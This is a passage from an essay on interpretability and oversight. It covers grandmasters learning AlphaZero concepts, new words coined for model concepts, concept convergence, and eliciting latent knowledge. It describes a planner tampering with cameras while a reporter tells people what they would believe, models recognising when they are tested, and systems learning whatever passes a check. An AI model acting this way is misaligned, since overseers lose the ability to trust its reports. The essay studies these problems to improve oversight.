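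The second filter was novelty. The team tried to rebuild each direction from $k$ typical directions of activity in grandmasters' games, $u_i^{h}$, and then from $k$ typical directions in AlphaZero's own games, $u_i^{a}$. The novelty score is the difference between the two errors:

$$\min_{\beta}\Big\lVert v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i u_i^{h}\Big\rVert^2-\min_{\gamma}\Big\lVert v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i u_i^{a}\Big\rVert^2$$

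A concept passed if its score was positive for every $k$ tested. This filter removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, so fewer than 2% of the original candidates passed both filters. The score measures what appears in human games, which is not quite the same as what people know. A grandmaster may understand an idea but avoid it because it looks too risky.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then studied three or four concepts each. They solved four puzzles per concept, saw AlphaZero's preferred play in those puzzles, and then solved new puzzles from the same concepts. Nobody gave them a name or description for any concept. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

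| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further, to provoke a pawn advance by Black, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king, which made a queen sacrifice worthwhile for White a few moves later. The grandmaster's score on puzzles for this concept improved from none of four to two of four.

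### What a study of four people can show

The grandmasters improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did worse on two and stayed the same on three. On average they solved 0.85 more puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because with these counts the standard error across 13 concepts can't be below about 0.32. The gain is therefore at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, not seven. Chance is still not the most likely explanation, but the evidence is much weaker than it would be if the reported error were correct.

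The lack of a control group is a bigger problem. After seeing a dozen strange solutions, a strong player might start looking for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they think top players are less susceptible because they routinely look for hidden ideas. A second group of grandmasters could have studied AlphaZero's play in unrelated positions and then taken the same final test. The team used this control with its machine students, training some of them on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The students trained on a concept's positions learned more, but they also did better on random positions, so part of their advantage may be that the selected positions taught chess in general better.

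Schut and colleagues call the human study a proof of concept, which is fair. It shows that examples alone can probably help experts find moves that a superhuman system prefers. It doesn't show that the experts learned the particular concepts, and Schut and colleagues concede that it is hard to see what two puzzles from the same concept have in common. By contrast, pathologists who learned to spot tumour cells beside fat could say what they were looking for.

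The study measured how well grandmasters learned to agree with AlphaZero, so they would have scored just as well for learning its mistakes. This hardly matters in chess, where AlphaZero is nearly always right, but an overseer must notice when a system is wrong. The teachability filter is also less reassuring for oversight, because the concepts that can't be taught may be the ones an overseer most needs to know about.

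Other studies of machine teaching have included controls. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes an experiment in which people could not reliably infer a relational concept from examples, but could apply a written definition that a program had learned. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025), three groups of people learned a strategy for finding faults in electrical circuits. One group learned alone, another with explanations from an AI pipeline, and a third with short explanations by a human expert. The researchers tested all three on related problems and concluded that explanations from language models are not yet good enough to teach such a strategy.

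### New words for machine concepts

Chess players can point at a board, but most overseers will have to discuss a system's concepts in words. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose coining new words for them. Ordinary language can perhaps describe any machine concept at sufficient length, but it is easier to build further ideas from a single word than from a paragraph, as "houseboat" and "courthouse" are built from "house". A new word also discourages people from assuming that a machine's concept matches a human one. Researchers at OpenAI found a neuron that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and named it the sentiment neuron. Calling its concept "sentiment-M", with M for machine, would have reminded readers that it might differ from human sentiment in ways nobody had yet discovered.

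To teach a language model a new word, the researchers add a token to its vocabulary. Every token has an embedding, the list of numbers that the model receives in place of the token. Training adjusts only the new token's embedding, so the model behaves exactly as before whenever the word is absent. In one experiment, the Gemma model wrote several answers to each request and scored them. The researchers then paired the answers it scored highest and lowest, and used these pairs to train a word for "good, by Gemma's standards".

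When they asked for answers that were extremely good in this sense, Gemma scored the answers 3.8 on average, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not good" answers. The difference is modest, partly because Gemma tends to give everything a 4 out of 5. When the request was for a tiramisu recipe, the "good" response was an effusive recipe, while the "not good" response was a refusal to provide unsafe recipes. The answers Gemma scored lowest were often refusals, so people had used the word to learn something about Gemma's standards that they could check.

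New words trained to steer a model aren't always necessary. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, trained Mistral 7B on one word for short answers and another for answers suited to children. An ordinary written instruction worked about as well as the word for short answers and better than the child-friendly one. Using both words together mostly cancelled the effect of the child-friendly word, which undercuts the method's advertised advantage that words can be combined. Neither concept could test the more important question of whether a new word can convey something that plain English can't.

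### Checking a model's own definition

In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) taught a small Gemma model new words for seven kinds of answer, using examples but no definitions. They then asked the model what the words meant. It described the word that produced wrong answers as "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers".

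To check such definitions, they replaced the new word in the request with the definition and measured how far the model's behaviour moved towards the training examples:

$$\text{gap closed}=\frac{\text{score with the definition}-\text{normal score}}{\text{score of the training examples}-\text{normal score}}$$

| Kind of answer | New word | Long definition | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
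| Short | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 39% |

Some synonyms worked even though no person would have suggested them. Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for the word that meant a single-sentence answer. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, closing 65% of the gap to a single sentence. The same request shortened the answers of Gemini, a larger Google model.

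However, many of the listed synonyms may come from the embedding each word started with rather than from the concept. Before training, the researchers gave the word for short answers the embedding of "accurate", and the model later listed "exact", "precise" and "accurate" as synonyms. The word for frequent use of "like" started as "single", and its synonyms were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". Training evidently changed what each word did without erasing its earlier meaning. Researchers could identify the synonyms that come from the concept by training the word again from a different embedding and keeping only those that recur.

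A high score also doesn't make a definition true. The long definition of the "wrong" word was an instruction to be enthusiastic and confused, or unhelpful and brief, or to reply with a random word. Any instruction that reliably ruins answers would score well, even if it ruins them differently from the trained word. A Gemini model wrote the definition by summarising Gemma's answers to a dozen questions, so the definition could have reflected the style of those answers instead of their content. The seven concepts also came from people, who already knew the right definitions, whereas nobody would know the right definition of a truly foreign concept.

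A better test is whether a person can use the definition to predict how the concept applies to new cases. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes that a person discuss a concept with a model and then label new examples, which researchers compare with the model's labels. A control group could receive the definition of a different word. The examples should include borderline cases, since two definitions can agree on all the typical ones. In another check, from *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026), researchers keep the candidate descriptions fixed and replace the model's activity with its activity on another text. If the same description still ranks first, it wasn't describing the activity.

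Researchers need such checks because a description can carry information without being true. Natural language autoencoders, for example, are trained to describe a model's activity well enough that it can be rebuilt from the description. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) compares two, both trained on a small Qwen model's activity. One started from an AI's sensible guesses about what the activity represented, and the other from deliberately false ones. After training, the first accounted for 70% of the variance in the activity and the second for 68%, although 99.3% of the second's claims were implausible. The first also became less accurate during training, with its share of plausible claims falling from 21% to 7.6%.

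The false descriptions still quoted the last word of the text correctly, which may be most of what the reconstruction step needs. The test used one small model and limited training data, and the version that Anthropic built for Claude Opus 4.6 did better. Its claims about a text's general theme were plausible 64% of the time, but its claims about details only 24%. An overseer should therefore not treat successful reconstruction as evidence that a particular sentence is true.

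The original method let a model read a new word but not write it. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (November 2026) also trains the numbers that let the model produce the word, and teaches the word with many questions about the concept. This could make real conversation possible, though a model that uses a word fluently may still define it wrongly.

### Whether concepts converge

Coining words would matter less if capable AI systems came to use human concepts anyway. John Wentworth, an independent researcher, set out one reason to expect this in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). Most details of a physical system make no difference far away. Someone studying a box of bouncing balls can forget their exact positions, because chaos soon makes this information useless, and keep only the total energy, the number of balls and the volume. If $X$ and $Y$ are the details of two distant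 systems and $S$ is a good summary, then

$$P(X,Y\mid S)=P(X\mid S)\,P(Y\mid S)$$

Wentworth's hypothesis applies the independence assumption of latent class analysis to the whole physical world. He proposed that most systems have summaries much simpler than themselves, that everyday human concepts are these summaries, and that many different kinds of mind will learn roughly the same ones. He planned to test these claims, first in simulations, and hoped eventually to build an "abstraction thermometer" that could find the natural concepts in any environment.

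A reader of *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* objected in the discussion that languages, cultures and even academic fields divide the world differently, although all people have nearly the same kind of brain. Wentworth's argument does seem stronger for "tree" than for "good answer" or "consent", and overseers are likely to need words like the last two. Two years later, *Natural Abstractions* formalised proofs of several results from Wentworth's theory but criticised the theory's progress and its relevance to AI safety.

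In 2024 Huh and colleagues made a related claim about existing networks, which they called the Platonic representation hypothesis. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) quotes them as saying that networks are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces". More precisely, they expect the similarity between two events' representations to reflect how much more often the events occur together than chance would predict:

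$$\mathrm{PMI}(a,b)=\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

If two events each happen 10% of the time and coincide 5% of the time, they occur together five times as often as independent events would. Any system that learned these frequencies accurately would represent the same similarities between events, whether it learned from text or pictures. Better models do seem to have more similar representations, which supports this.

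Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, subjected that evidence to a null model, as Dinga's group had done for the depression subtypes. They found that making networks deeper or wider can raise similarity scores even without any real increase in agreement. After they corrected for this by comparing the scores with those from shuffled data, most of the convergence in the overall arrangement of representations disappeared. What survived was agreement about neighbours. If $N_i^A$ and $N_i^B$ are the $k$ items closest to item $i$ in two networks, the measure is the average overlap:

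$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_i^A\cap N_i^B|}{k}$$

With 1,000 items and ten neighbours each, unrelated networks would share about 1% of their neighbours. Real networks share significantly more than that, even when one processes images and the other text, but they don't agree on how far away the neighbours are. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) adds that there is still no consensus on what the networks are supposed to be converging to.

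Shared neighbours are some evidence of shared structure, but two systems with the same neighbours can still have different categories. If two networks placed every patient at the same point on MacQueen's disk, each patient would have the same neighbours in both, but the networks could still divide the patients along different diameters. Correlations also can't settle what a representation stands for, as *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues. If every cow in the training pictures stands on grass, the same network activity could represent "cow" or "cow on grass", and a second network trained on similar pictures could have the same ambiguity.

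Most of this research also compares networks with each other, while overseers need to know whether networks agree with people. The evidence from chess is mixed. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) found that researchers could detect many human concepts in the program's activity, even though it had never seen a human game. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied another network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50–65% in the deeper ones. The deeper layers may encode the same concepts in a form the detectors missed. But the pattern fits what Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim say in reply to those who expect automatic convergence. They argue that the gap between human and machine concepts may narrow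 as machines approach human ability and widen again once they pass it.

### Translating what a model knows

Even if people and an AI system shared all their concepts, the system might not report honestly. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) consider a model that predicts what cameras will show, and a planner that looks for actions whose predicted pictures look good to people. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras. The prediction model may represent the tampering internally, since it has to predict the false picture, while the people watching see nothing wrong. In *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center, which published their work, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a person's.

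Their main example is a vault that protects a diamond. The obvious solution is to train a "reporter", which reads the prediction model's activity and answers questions such as whether the diamond is safe. People can supply correct answers for ordinary cases. But two very different reporters fit those answers equally well:

| Case | Diamond | Cameras show it | Reporter that translates what the model knows | Reporter that predicts what people would believe |
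|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | Present | Yes | Safe | Safe |
| Ordinary theft | Gone | No | Stolen | Stolen |
| Theft with false pictures | Gone | Yes | Stolen | Safe |

People can't add the third case to the training data if the false pictures fool them too. Stability and replication don't help either, because researchers could train the second reporter many times and get the same wrong answer. In the discussion of *Implications of automated ontology identification*, one contributor argues more generally that if two possible worlds agree on every easy case but differ on a hard one, no method can find the right answer to the hard case from the easy ones alone. A safe reporter would have to decline to answer, as the brain tumour classifier did when no class scored at least 0.9.

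Researchers could avoid this only by adding assumptions, for example that a direct translation is simpler to learn than a model of human beliefs. That may be true only for some questions. Christiano has also argued, in a talk called *Eliciting latent knowledge*, that a partial solution would achieve much of what is needed to use powerful AI safely, even if it worked only where there is little doubt about what the model has learned or how to describe it. The question of whether the cameras are working meets that condition, but the question of whether a new economic policy is good for people probably doesn't.

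### Real patterns and artefacts

Some of the patterns a model learns may have no human translation because people can't perceive them. Adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a network misclassify them, first raised this possibility. A famous one looks like a panda to people, but a network labels it a gibbon. Researchers initially suspected that networks were too sensitive to fine detail, and smoothing or rotating an image did defeat some attacks, but they later found others that still worked after such changes.

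In *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning* (2020), the philosopher Cameron Buckner reviews evidence that networks may be detecting features in adversarial images that help with prediction but that people can't make sense of. If so, the error is partly ours, because we took the features for noise. But a predictive feature can also be an artefact, a product of the way an instrument works. Buckner argues that researchers need a theory of the artefacts deep learning produces before they can say which features deserve scientific study.

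Both possibilities can be true. An approaching ambulance's siren sounds higher because the ambulance is moving. A listener who thought the siren itself had changed would be wrong, but one who understood the cause could use the pitch to estimate the ambulance's speed. The link between DNA fragment length and Alzheimer's disease might likewise be due partly to biology and partly to how laboratories stored the blood.

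An overseer who dismissed every feature that people cannot interpret would lose real knowledge, but some predictive features reflect only quirks of the camera, the training data or the network. The natural test is to change these. If a pattern persists with other cameras, other training data and a differently built network, it is less likely to be an artefact. Networks trained on similar data may share quirks, though, so this test can be too easy to pass.

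### How far the medical comparison holds

Doctors can check a proposed subtype against outcomes that don't depend on anyone's theory, above all death. AI overseers have equally solid outcomes for some tasks, such as whether a chess program wins or whether software passes its tests. But the harm from a bad plan may appear only after years, and overseers want to prevent disasters, not wait for them to happen and collect data. In the vault example, the system can also tamper with the measurement, whereas sepsis can't change a patient's recorded date of death.

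Medical researchers have also had time to validate new categories. Seven years passed between the publication of the four sepsis subtypes and the study that reran the method in Stockholm, Oxford and Oslo. AI companies replace their models much faster than that, and a new model may not have its predecessor's concepts. But AI researchers can copy a model and run thousands of versions of an experiment in a day, without waiting for a drug to wear off, so they lack time mainly for studying slow effects on the world.

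Unlike a disease in a clinical trial, a language model sometimes recognises that it is being tested, and this is the hardest difference to make up for. According to Noqta (2026), Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 found signs of unstated awareness of being tested in about 16% of tasks that involved destructive code and 26% of problems from a coding benchmark, but in under 1% of real conversations. These figures come from a natural language autoencoder, so they depend on how accurate its descriptions are, and the tool may only have picked up that the test material looked artificial. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) changed models' internal activity while they answered test questions, and three of the four models examined this way then said more often that they were being tested. The change may have brought out something the models already represented, or it may have introduced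 the idea.

Training creates a related problem even if a model isn't trying to deceive anyone. A system rewarded for passing a check can learn whatever passes it, as the autoencoder did when its reconstructions improved but its claims became less plausible. Doctors worry about drugs that improve a blood test without helping the patient, but the disease isn't optimised to produce a good test result.

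Several of the medical tests don't depend on recording deaths or following cases for years. Researchers can compare a proposed concept with what the same method finds in scrambled networks or shuffled data, retrain the method to see whether the concept returns, and check whether a plain instruction or a simple probe works as well. These tests examine the model's activity or its immediate behaviour, and they remain trustworthy as long as developers don't also use them as training targets. But none of them would distinguish the two reporters in the vault, because both could pass.

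Experiments in the style of a drug trial still work in part. Researchers can change a feature at random and compare how the model behaves. But the result applies to real use only if the model behaves the same way there, so at least some trials should use inputs that are indistinguishable from ordinary requests. Testing whether people can recognise a concept also still works, provided that they predict new cases, don't know the answers, and are compared with a control group. The grandmasters met the first two conditions.

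Overseers also have an advantage over doctors because they can create the condition they want to detect. They can train a model to have a hidden motive and see whether investigators who don't know the motive find it. Noqta reports that AI agents with a natural language autoencoder uncovered such motives 12–15% of the time on one benchmark, compared with under 3% for other methods. That is a large improvement, but the agents still failed at least 85% of the time. Planted motives may also be easier to find than those that arise on their own.

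These differences weaken a popular argument for accepting systems that nobody can explain. Alex John London's case for using unexplained treatments relied on careful tests of whether the treatments do what doctors want. The same reasoning applies to an AI system whose results are quick to check and hard to fake, so people can use its concepts without sharing them. But when results arrive late or pass through instruments the system can influence, accuracy on past tests is weaker evidence, and overseers have more reason than doctors to demand an explanation.
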